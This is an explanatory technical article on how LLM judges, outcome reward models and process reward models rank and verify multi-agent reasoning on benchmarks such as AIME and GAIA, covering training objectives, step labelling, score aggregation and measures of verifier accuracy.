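# LLM judges, outcome reward models and process reward models as verifiers of multi-agent reasoning on hard mathematics

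## Teams of language models and why their work is checked

A large language model (LLM) produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. A multi-agent system uses several LLM calls to work on a single question. Each call, or agent, has its own instructions and input, and a program passes messages between them. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes multi-agent systems from single agents by communication: a single agent works with tools such as a code interpreter, while the agents in a multi-agent system also exchange messages. Developers hope that agents can work on parts of a problem in parallel, and that each will do better with less irrelevant text in its input.

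Agents in a team build on text that other agents wrote, so an error in an early message can become a premise of every later one. This risk has led to interest in verifiers, which are models that score or rank candidate pieces of reasoning without access to the correct answer, so that the system can continue from the best candidate and drop the rest. Verifiers had already shown promise with single models. Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-ProVe*, ran the first systematic test of whether they also help teams.

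### A debate over one problem

Debate is among the simplest multi-agent designs. In the version Venkataramani and colleagues ran, two agents first answer the question separately. Each then receives the other's answer and revises its own, for three rounds in all. The program picks one of the two final answers at random.

A convenient example comes from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The first problem on one of the 2025 papers is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the number b + 7 must divide 56. The base is greater than 9, so b + 7 is greater than 16, and the only divisors of 56 that large are 28 and 56. The bases are therefore 21 and 49, and their sum is 70.

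Suppose that agent A gets this right in round one, while agent B applies the condition "greater than 9" to the divisor b + 7 instead of to b. B then lists the divisors 14, 28 and 56, which give the bases 7, 21 and 49 and the answer 77. In round two, A receives B's message, which contains the same equation as A's own work and one more divisor, so A wrongly adds base 7 and changes its answer to 77. B receives A's answer of 70 but keeps its longer list. In round three, both agents keep 77, so the random pick returns 77. If the debate had stopped after round one, the pick would have had an even chance of being right.

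A trajectory is the ordered record of what the agents wrote and did. The trajectory here has six messages, and the first three alone, for example, would be a partial trajectory. Among the systems for which Venkataramani and colleagues counted steps, the average length ranged from 4.4 steps in DyLAN, which selects its agents afresh for each question, to 21.6 in MAS-Zero, where a model designs the team during the run. Length matters because errors accumulate. If all 22 steps in a trajectory must be right, and each has an independent 98 percent chance of being right, the whole trajectory is right only 64 percent of the time. Real teams are somewhat less fragile because a later agent can repair an earlier mistake, which is the purpose of holding a debate.

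Failures of this sort are common enough that researchers have catalogued them. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a study that sorted the breakdowns in 1,600 annotated records from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 failure modes.

### Generating, ranking and continuing

Venkataramani and colleagues added verifiers to six existing multi-agent systems using the same loop. At each checkpoint, the system generates N candidate continuations instead of one (they used N = 3). The verifier ranks the candidates, and the system adds the top one to the trajectory and continues to the next checkpoint. The loop never backtracks to a rejected candidate. Checkpoints can come after each agent's call or after each full round of the system.

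In the debate above, a checkpoint after every call would mean three drafts of B's first message. If one of them applies the condition to b and the verifier ranks it first, A never receives the spurious base 7. Ranking can't help if all three drafts contain the error. When each draft has a 60 percent chance of being right and the drafts are independent, at least one of three is right about 94 percent of the time. A verifier that never errs would therefore raise accuracy to about 94 percent, compared with 60 percent for random ranking. In practice the ceiling is lower, because drafts from one model tend to share mistakes. The loop also costs more money, since six calls become 18, plus six calls to the verifier.

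The verifiers differ in what they evaluate. An LLM judge is a language model, either general-purpose or fine-tuned for evaluation, that receives the question and the candidates as text. It assesses the candidates on the criteria in its prompt, which in MAS-ProVe were correctness, quality of reasoning, completeness and logical consistency, and writes an explanation before ranking them. An outcome reward model takes the question and a complete solution and returns a single number, which does not show where an error might be. A process reward model scores each intermediate step or partial solution, and each score is roughly the likelihood that the work so far will lead to a correct answer.

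Given B's message, a good judge would write that 7 is not greater than 9. A good process reward model would give a low score to the line that admits the divisor 14, and a good outcome reward model would give a low score to the finished solution.

### The two tests

AIME suits this kind of experiment because grading is trivial. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*, a packaged version of the test for AI models, students have three hours for 15 problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A grading program only has to compare two integers. It gives full credit to a right answer that rests on bad reasoning and none to a nearly perfect solution with a slip in the last line. The organisers set two papers a year, so a full year's set has only 30 questions, and each question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

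GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, consists of questions with short factual answers, most of which a model has to look up. Venkataramani and colleagues used 103 of its questions on information extraction, 93 of which require tools such as web search or file processing, and gave every team a search engine. For one question, a team must find the length of the sea star in one researcher's 2002 feeding study of harlequin shrimp and give it as a rounded percentage of the shrimp's total length in another researcher's 2017 paper. The division is easy, but a team can go wrong in finding the two papers and the right measurement in each. A verifier that sees only the agents' text may be unable to tell a correct measurement from a plausible but wrong one. GAIA's creators sorted the questions into three levels by the number of steps and tools they need; 39 of the 103 are at the easiest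 level, 52 at the middle and 12 at the hardest. Answers must also follow strict formatting rules, with no commas in numbers and no units unless requested.

### How hard AIME still is

AIME is no longer hard for the strongest models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, which pools the 2024 and 2025 papers, in April 2026 with 98.13 percent. Human contestants, who must place near the top of an earlier competition to qualify, have historically had a median of four to six correct answers out of 15. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated. The top score on the 2026 problems is also high, at 99.2 on LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* tracker.

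Models now also solve most of the questions in much harder collections. FrontierMath is a set of 300 questions from the research group Epoch AI. They range from upper-undergraduate level to ones that challenge even Fields Medal winners, according to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that models' scores rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. On Tier 4, the hardest part, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 97.6 percent for that model and 87.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI has moved on to questions without known answers. Its list of 2026 publications, *AI in math*, includes a September benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August, which AI systems must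 prove or disprove.

"Hard mathematics" therefore has to mean mathematics that is hard for the model whose work the verifier checks. In MAS-ProVe that model was mainly OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Venkataramani and colleagues ran it alone 30 times on every question, and it averaged 58.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 42.0 percent on AIME 2025. It was right in at most ten of its 30 attempts on 16 of the 30 questions from 2025, so there were many errors for a verifier to catch.

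However, Vals AI measured 91.46 percent for GPT-5-mini on the same two years' questions, averaged over eight runs, which is about 41 points higher. Different settings, such as how much the model may reason before it answers, could produce a gap that large. Whatever the cause, MAS-ProVe tested verifiers on a fairly weak configuration of the model, and a stronger one would have made far fewer errors for them to find.

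### Whether teams beat single models

The case for using teams at all is weaker than their popularity suggests. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six frameworks that design or configure their own teams with a much cheaper method: one model answers the question five times, reasoning step by step, and the most common answer wins. The tests covered mathematics, science questions, software repair and document research, and the models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most settings the majority vote matched or beat the teams, frequently at less than a tenth of the cost. Teams showed a significant advantage only on HLE-Maths, a set of graduate-level problems from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The Gemini figures come from a single run, because of the expense.)

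Other groups have reached similar conclusions. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* reports that the apparent advantage of teams comes largely from the extra computing they use, with some important exceptions. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, found that working together can stop helping models once they are capable enough.

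Jwalapuram and colleagues built a task to show that teams can still be useful. Each problem gives 30 days of share prices for several companies and a set of investors' trades, and asks which investor could first (or last) have hit a profit or loss target. The work can be divided by investor. GPT-5 with majority voting scored 57.0 percent. The best automatic framework added 6.0 points at nearly twice the cost, while a hand-designed team scored 96.5 percent at about the same cost as majority voting. Some of that gain surely comes from ordinary software, since a fixed program assigns the hand-designed team's subtasks and makes the final comparison. GPT-4o gained nothing even from the expert design, because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors that dividing the work could not fix.

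The same researchers examined the automatic teams, five of which also appear in MAS-ProVe, and found less collaboration than one would expect from their designs. DyLAN's agents all agreed immediately in about 70 percent of cases with GPT-4o and in over 90 percent with GPT-5. Replacing its specialist roles with identical general assistants raised accuracy slightly, from 53.4 to 54.4 percent. AFlow searches for a good workflow before it sees the test questions, and half of its 14 final designs essentially ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. If repeated calls to a model keep giving the same answer, a verifier has few different answers to choose from.

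MAS-Zero already has its own verifier, which picks the final answer from nine candidates. Four come from standard methods and five from successive rounds in which the system redesigns its team. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that when GPT-4o was the verifier, it picked the first candidate on the list more than 45 percent of the time. The five redesigned teams, more than half of the list, supplied less than 15 percent of the final answers. The researchers attribute this to position bias, a tendency to favour whatever comes first. The first candidate is always the plain step-by-step answer, so a preference for plain answers might also explain part of the pattern.

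## How each type of verifier arrives at a score

In MAS-ProVe's loop, a verifier ranks three candidates. Reward models compute a number for each candidate, while judges usually write out a verdict. The meaning of a reward model's number depends on its training. A score of 0.8 can mean that a solution is probably right, that one step is probably sound, or that the solver is in a good position to finish. If the model was trained on preferences, 0.8 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

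### Scores for a finished answer

Most reward models start as ordinary language models. A language model computes a long list of numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word), and its last layer turns that list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this last layer with a small "scalar head" that returns one number. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a head with two linear layers in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. In an outcome reward model, the score is the number at the final token of the solution.

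Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers in 2021 to choose among answers to school-level word problems. The recipe needs only questions with known answers. A model writes many solutions, and a program labels each one y = 1 if its final answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. The reward model outputs a probability p that the solution is correct, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

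L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If an outcome reward model gives a solution a 0.9 probability of being correct, the loss is 0.11 when the solution is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, so training penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. As in AIME grading, only the final answer counts, so a solution with the right answer gets full credit even if its reasoning is flawed.

A preference reward model has the same kind of head but learns from different data. Each training example is a pair of responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a person or another model preferred. If r₁ is the score of the preferred response and r₂ the score of the other, the loss is

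L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88 percent chance of winning, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Adding 100 to every score would leave these results unchanged, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

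The "reward model" in MAS-ProVe, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is of this second kind. Its developers built its training set from preference pairs that people and AI systems curated together. Venkataramani and colleagues used it to score outcomes, which it can do, but a preference may rest on clarity or completeness as well as correctness. When both responses in a pair are wrong, the loss still pushes one above the other. The MAS-ProVe results for this model therefore don't show how an outcome reward model trained on checked mathematical answers would have done. (There are also preference models trained on records of multi-agent runs, such as the one in *MAS-Loop* (2026).)

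### Labels for single steps

A process reward model uses a scalar head to score a solution at the end of every step, so its training data needs a label for every step. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected these labels by paying people to mark the steps of model-written solutions. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full dataset, PRM800K, has 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions, a scale few groups can afford to repeat.

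The cheap alternative is Monte Carlo estimation. A model takes the solution up to the step in question and finishes it K times, and a program counts how many of the K continuations end in the correct answer:

MC = (continuations that end correctly) / K

To label solution steps, Zhang and colleagues collected about 500,000 questions with known answers, generated six to eight solutions for each, split the solutions into steps at blank lines and ran eight continuations from every step. A "soft" label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, such as 3/8. A "hard" label is 1 if any of the eight reaches it and 0 if none do. They dropped every step after the first one labelled 0, since a step built on an error is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

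Performance fell as the researchers raised the hard-label rule's threshold in steps of one eighth, up to seven eighths, even though the original rule looks very lenient.

Two tests compared reward models trained on labels from different sources. In best-of-8 selection, a 7-billion-parameter model answers each question eight times and the reward model picks one answer. In ProcessBench, a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on error-free ones, so a verifier that approves everything scores zero.

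| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on human labels was by far the best at finding errors, even though it used less than a third of the data and its labels covered problems from only one benchmark. The ranking reversed in best-of-8 selection, but the differences were small, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2, better than all three models.

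To improve the automatic labels, Zhang and colleagues combined two of the sources, a method they call consensus filtering. A 72-billion-parameter language model, prompted as a judge, reviews each solution paragraph by paragraph and stops at the first error. The solution stays in the training set only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels place the error at the same step. About 40 percent of the 860,000 samples remained, and a model trained on them performed about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

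This pipeline produced Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the process reward model in MAS-ProVe. The model's training therefore relied partly on a prompted judge, the same type of verifier that MAS-ProVe later compared it with.

### Valid steps and promising positions

A more serious problem with Monte Carlo labels than noise is that they measure how likely the solver is to reach the right answer from a given point, rather than whether the last step was valid. Zhang and colleagues call a model that predicts future success a value model and reserve "process reward model" for one that checks the current step. Venkataramani and colleagues, however, define process reward models by the likelihood of reaching a correct outcome, which is Zhang's definition of a value model.

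The bases problem from the debate example shows how a step's hard label can differ from its validity. A solver who admits the divisor 14 has made an invalid step. But a continuation may still reach the right answer of 70 by rejecting 14, which gives base 7 and is therefore too small. If one continuation in five makes that correction, the chance that at least one of eight does so is 83 percent, so the invalid step will usually get a hard label of 1.

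The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If a step is valid but the model reaches the correct answer from there only one time in ten, all eight continuations fail 43 percent of the time, and the step gets a 0. Soft labels avoid these all-or-nothing errors, but they give valid steps low labels when the problem is hard. An estimate from eight continuations is also rough. When the true rate is 50 percent, its standard deviation is about 18 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found little difference between soft and hard labels on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after consensus filtering.

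*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to get closer to validity by measuring how much a step changes the success rate. It divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it and accepts the step if the ratio is at least 0.8. If admitting the divisor 14 cuts the success rate from 60 to 20 percent, the ratio is 0.33 and the step fails, although some continuations still succeed. A valid step on a hard problem passes as long as the success rate does not fall much. *GenPRM* also uses more continuations, between 32 and 128 per step, with the most on the hardest questions.

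Validity may not be what a search needs, however, because a step can be true but useless, and a greedy loop like the one in MAS-ProVe would keep it anyway. Zhang and colleagues tried such a loop with a single model, which proposed eight candidates for each next step and kept the one with the highest score. Averaged over seven benchmarks, one unaided attempt scored 57.4 percent and a majority vote over eight attempts scored 62.5. The loop scored 63.5 with their 7-billion-parameter process reward model and 66.6 with the 72-billion one. A 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model scored 66.5 by choosing among eight finished solutions, so checking every step added almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that value models may suit this kind of search better, or that the search should be able to backtrack.

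### From step scores to one score

To compare two solutions, a process reward model's step scores have to become a single number. The usual choices are the minimum, the product, the mean and the last step's score, and they can disagree. Take two four-step solutions with these invented scores:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
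| Solution X | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Solution Y | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The minimum and the product put Y first. The mean and the last score put X first.

The right way to combine the step scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, X very likely contains an error at step 3, and a high score at step 4 doesn't remove it, so taking the minimum or the product is sensible. If each score is the probability of eventually succeeding, X's chances fell at step 3 and recovered at step 4, perhaps because step 4 discarded the base that step 3 had wrongly admitted. The last score then already takes the earlier steps into account, and multiplying all four would count the same uncertainty several times.

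Multiplying step scores penalises longer solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give 0.60, which is lower than the 0.66 from four steps scored 0.90 each. Averaging the scores can hide an error, since a 20-step solution with one step scored 0 and the other nineteen scored 1 still averages 0.95.

Zhang and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that models trained on Monte Carlo labels should use the last score, and that models trained on human or judge labels should use the product or the minimum. In best-of-8 selection, one of their Monte Carlo models reached 65.4 percent with the last score and 64.3 with the product, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 66.1 with the last score and 67.6 with the product. But the rule holds only loosely. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, an earlier model trained on Monte Carlo labels, did slightly better with the minimum than with the last score. And when a stronger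 model wrote the solutions, the three methods came within 0.2 points of one another for the Monte Carlo model that had done better with the last score.

Some process reward models behave much like outcome reward models in practice. Four of the open models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally states the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions. When the lowest step score is used as the score for the whole solution, the score for those solutions is just that of the answer. The researchers attribute this to developers tuning the models on best-of-N selection, which rewards picking right answers whatever the quality of the steps.

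### What a judge is asked to do

An LLM judge keeps its language-modelling head and writes its assessment as text. A general-purpose model can do this with only a prompt and no further training, and the prompt determines what kind of verdict it gives.

A pointwise prompt contains one candidate, which the judge grades. Zhang and colleagues had judges mark every step 1 or 0 and ranked solutions by the share of steps marked 1, which is the mean rule again. A pairwise prompt contains two candidates, and the judge picks the better one. Choosing among N candidates then takes N − 1 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or N(N − 1)/2 if every candidate is compared with every other. A listwise prompt contains all the candidates, and the judge ranks them in a single call, but the input is longer.

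Comparing solutions side by side often helps a judge, but not always. Zhang and colleagues used two open models as judges in best-of-8 selection. With solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, pairwise prompts raised accuracy from 65.3 to 67.6 percent for the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and from 65.5 to 66.6 percent for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. With solutions from a 72-billion-parameter model, they raised QwQ's accuracy from 68.9 to 70.3 percent but lowered Qwen2.5's from 69.0 to 67.7 percent. One possible reason is that a single bad comparison can eliminate the best solution in a knockout.

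MAS-ProVe gave its general-purpose judges a listwise prompt. They were told to rank the candidates from best to worst in a list such as "2,1,3", and not to be swayed by length or formatting. The released code keeps the first candidate if it receives no ranking.

Venkataramani and colleagues give an example of GPT-5-mini working on an AIME 2025 problem, which asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², the subset must include at least one of the three divisors divisible by 3⁴ and at least one of the five divisible by 5². None of the three candidate solutions, all partial, had reached an answer.

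The judge first solved the problem itself, counting 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768, a probability of 109/128. It then ranked candidate 2 last for multiplying the two conditions together as if they were independent. This was clearly right, because candidate 2's formula gives 55,552 subsets, more than exist. Candidates 1 and 3 both counted the subsets that meet each condition separately, using formulas that look different but give the same numbers. The judge ranked candidate 3 first because that candidate had worked out the numbers and noted that they still needed combining. It called candidate 1 "less polished", so style may have helped decide between these two, despite the warning in the prompt.

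Developers can also fine-tune a judge. FARE-20B, the specialist judge in MAS-ProVe, was fine-tuned from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B on several kinds of evaluation task, with an emphasis on reasoning. In its prompt, the candidates are labelled A, B and C, and the judge must give an explanation followed by the letter of the best one, so it does not rank the others. The prompt seems to be lightly edited from a pairwise one, since it still refers to "both responses" in places.

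Fine-tuning may change how readily a judge accepts a proof more than how well it reasons. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train judges of written proofs, rewarding them for correct verdicts. Their performance on proofs improved significantly, but the researchers attribute most of the gain to better calibration rather than better mathematics. A better prompt might therefore achieve some of the same gain, since the untrained judges ranged from too lenient to too strict depending on the prompt.

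### Reading the judge's probabilities

A judge that grades from 1 to 5 will often give two good-looking candidates the same grade, which leaves the program no basis for choosing between them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) gets a finer score from the same judge. Just before a language model writes a grade, it has a probability for each possible grade. Ordinary judging keeps only the most likely grade, while this method averages all the grades, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the model gives candidate A a 55 percent chance of a 5 and a 45 percent chance of a 4, and candidate B a 70 percent chance of a 5 and a 30 percent chance of a 4. Ordinary judging gives both a 5, but their expected grades are 4.55 and 4.70, so B ranks higher.

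The full score averages over several criteria and repeated readings as well:

R = (1 / CK) Σ p(v) φ(v)

Here v is a possible grade, p(v) its probability and φ(v) its numerical value. The sum runs over all grades, C criteria and K repetitions. The prompt contains two candidates, each to be graded from 1 to 20. Letters represent the 20 grades so that the program can read the probability of each one directly.

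To pick a winner, Kwok and colleagues rescale R to run from 0 to 1 and use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between two candidates' scores into a win probability, without any training. Since the largest possible difference is 1, no candidate can have more than a 73 percent chance of winning one comparison, so the ranking needs several. The tournament starts by arranging the candidates in a random circle and comparing neighbours. Every candidate appears once in first position and once in second, which should cancel any position bias. The tournament then compares each of the k leaders with every other candidate. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes at most 74 comparisons in total, compared with 190 for a full round robin.

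For example, one task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, was to speed up a database query without changing its output. One of two attempts had never properly checked that the output was the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the attempts 100 times. Its grades from 1 to 5 put the correct attempt ahead 12 times and tied the two 88 times. The expected grade on the same scale put the correct attempt ahead 69 times and behind 31 times, and the 20-point scale raised the 69 to 77. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties at random would have put the correct attempt ahead about 56 times, so the improvement is smaller than it looks.

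Some companies don't let users see token probabilities, so in another experiment Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. Scores from those probabilities put the correct attempt ahead in 80.1 percent of pairs, compared with 74.9 percent for GPT-5.5's own whole-number grades. But the grades tied in 10.9 percent of pairs, and each tie counted as a miss. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the 74.9 percent to just over 80, about the same as with Gemini's probabilities.

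The mathematics results, which include AIME and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), are for best-of-N selection among finished solutions. The budget is the amount of verification in multiples of N, the number of candidates.

| Method | Verification budget | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no verifier | none | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Pointwise judge | N | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| V1, an earlier pairwise method | 3N | 86.0 | 73.3 |
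| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 2N | 90.0 | 73.3 |

On AIME, an ordinary pointwise judge accounts for 11.8 of the 18.5 points gained. LLM-as-a-Verifier adds the other 6.7 points, which would be two questions on a 30-question set, but uses twice the budget. On HMMT, it beats the pointwise judge by 9.8 points, but V1 does equally well, so seeing candidates side by side may matter more than reading probabilities. Kwok and colleagues do show that LLM-as-a-Verifier needs less verification on HMMT, since V1 needed 1.5 times as much to reach the same score.

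### Process reward models that write

Another way to build a process reward model is to read a probability from a language model's output. Zhao and colleagues describe a progression of three designs. The standard design has a scalar head. A "direct generative" model keeps its language-modelling head and learns to answer Yes or No for each step, and its score is the probability of Yes. A full generative model first writes a critique of the step, so the probability of Yes depends on the critique.

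GenPRM also writes and runs a short Python program to check the step, then reads the result before answering. For the divisor step in the bases problem, the program could list every base above 9 that works, which would exclude base 7. The model can also repeat the whole check several times and average the scores, which uses more computing but gives a more reliable score. Repetition doesn't help a scalar head, because it gives the same score every time for the same text.

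Training such a model requires critiques as well as labels. Zhao and colleagues had QwQ-32B write critiques and checking programs. They then discarded every solution where an LLM judge disagreed with their relative-progress labels at any step, which removed about 51 percent and left 23,000 examples.

Khalifa and colleagues needed even fewer. They had QwQ-32B-Preview critique solutions from PRM800K and kept only critiques that matched the human label on every step, followed the required format and weren't too long. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1 percent of PRM800K. Fine-tuning the largest of their ThinkPRM models took about four and a half hours on one graphics processor.

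One sample critique checks a solution about a 4 × 2 × 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. It confirms that the original surface area is 40. It then rechecks the claim that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts it by reasoning about the corner. The check of each step ends with a verdict that a program can extract.

Before fine-tuning, the same models often failed to reach a verdict when prompted as judges. Some repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and others solved the problem from scratch without ever judging the solution they were given. Training on the 1,000 critiques fixed most of this, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 F1 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. Much of a gain this large must come from learning to finish and give a verdict.

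*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (November 2026) replaces the single score with a certificate. Separate agents break a solution into claims, run checks on them and audit the results, and the system can abstain when there isn't enough evidence.

Some verifiers can be classed as either LLM judges or process reward models, depending mostly on whose definition is used. Like FARE-20B, ThinkPRM is a language model fine-tuned to write critiques, but it gives a verdict on each step, while FARE-20B picks a winner among whole responses. ThinkPRM's developers call it a process reward model, but it counts as an LLM judge in MAS-ProVe, which sorts verifiers by whether they write their assessment in words or only return a number.

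## What it means for a verifier to be accurate

A verifier's accuracy can mean two things. Direct accuracy is how often its verdicts match known labels, such as whether a solution is correct or where it first goes wrong. Selection accuracy is how often the system answers correctly when the verifier chooses among the candidates. The MAS-ProVe scores on AIME and GAIA measure selection accuracy. A verifier can be better than another on one measure and worse on the other.

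### Comparing verdicts with labels

A program can label AIME answers as right or wrong, but labelling single steps usually takes an expert, and even experts find some steps hard to label. For example, if a solver gets x = 2 where the right value is 3, the next line may be valid algebra applied to the wrong number. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this difficulty by labelling only the first wrong step.

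Their test has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to problems that range from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first error in each solution, using a reference solution for comparison. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on the label. They lost about 30 percent of the solutions during annotation, so the remaining labels are fairly reliable, but the most debatable cases are probably missing.

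Plain accuracy is a poor measure when most steps are valid. If 96 steps in 100 are valid, a verifier that approves everything is 96 percent accurate. The F1 score corrects for this by taking the harmonic mean of E, the accuracy on flawed solutions, and C, the accuracy on error-free ones:

F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

A flawed solution counts towards E only if the verifier names the exact step where the first error occurs. The process reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels had an E of 29.8 percent and a C of 86.3 percent on the hardest quarter of the test's sources, Omni-MATH. Its F1 is 44.3, while the ordinary average would be 58. That ordinary average is called balanced accuracy, and it gives 50 percent to a verifier that approves everything. (In most of machine learning, "F1" means a different quantity, calculated from precision and recall.)

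ProcessBench no longer separates strong verifiers well. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on it, and they scored between 79.8 and 84.9. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on PRM800K's human labels, scored 83.0.

Direct accuracy can also come from shortcuts. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes a deliberately silly rule for grading proofs. The rule rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle", otherwise accepts it if the text contains three hyphens in a row, and rejects everything else. It was right 65 percent of the time on one set of human-graded proofs, compared with 61 percent for GPT-4.1. It worked because language models often fail at geometry, and because the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs put hyphens between sections.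 The human graders were only about 90 percent accurate on this set, which makes it hard to rank the best verifiers.

### From verdicts to answers

Selection accuracy depends on the candidates as well as the verifier, so a fairer measure is the share of the available gain that a verifier captures:

share = (selected − unselected) / (oracle − unselected)

The unselected score is what the system gets without a verifier, for instance by picking a candidate at random. The oracle score is what it would get if it picked a correct candidate whenever there was one. A share of 0 means the verifier left the unselected score unchanged, 1 means it raised the score to the oracle score, and a negative share means it lowered the score.

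*Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) gives the numbers needed to calculate this for programming problems. A model wrote five programs for each problem. The first program was right 72.3 percent of the time, and at least one of the five was right 84.1 percent of the time, so picking a correct program whenever there was one would have gained 11.7 points.

| How the system chose | Score | Share of gain | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
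|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the problem's public tests | 80.5 | 69% | 235 | 0 |
| LLM from the same model family | 75.8 | 30% | 199 | 98 |
| Running tests that a model wrote | 75.0 | 23% | 80 | 2 |

The LLM and the model-written tests captured similar shares of the possible gain, but the LLM changed many outcomes, a third of them for the worse, while the tests seldom changed any. On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, Hu found that LLM selectors did more harm than good. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, choosing well could gain only 3 points, or about six questions, because the five answers to each question were usually identical. One lucky choice therefore changes the share by 17 percentage points.

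A verifier that is usually right can still lose much of the gain a perfect verifier would give over a single answer. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered each question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 32 times. Its accuracy was 20.9 percent with one answer and 77.2 percent with a perfect verifier. Flipping 10 percent of the perfect verifier's verdicts reduced accuracy to 53.1 percent, which preserved 57 percent of the gain. Flipping 30 percent reduced it to 28.7 percent, which preserved only 14 percent of the gain and was well below the 45.5 percent from a simple majority vote.

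The reason is that wrong candidates greatly outnumber right ones on hard questions, so even a low rate of false acceptances produces many of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works this out mathematically. Let p be the chance that a candidate is right, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a right candidate and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the system picks at random among the accepted candidates, then its chance of being right approaches this limit as the number of candidates grows:

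τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose that a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct candidates and 10 percent of wrong ones, and that its verdicts are independent. If half the candidates are correct, choosing one that the verifier accepts gives a correct answer at most 90 percent of the time. If only one in twenty is correct, this limit falls to 32 percent, and generating more candidates cannot raise it.

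The same verifier looks much better when N is small. With three candidates per question, as in MAS-ProVe, and a one-in-twenty chance that each is correct, it would raise accuracy from 5 to about 12 percent, where an oracle would score 14. With 32 candidates it would reach 32 percent, where an oracle would score 81. Its share of gain falls from 76 to 36 percent although the verifier has not changed, so shares are comparable only between verifiers that choose from the same candidates.

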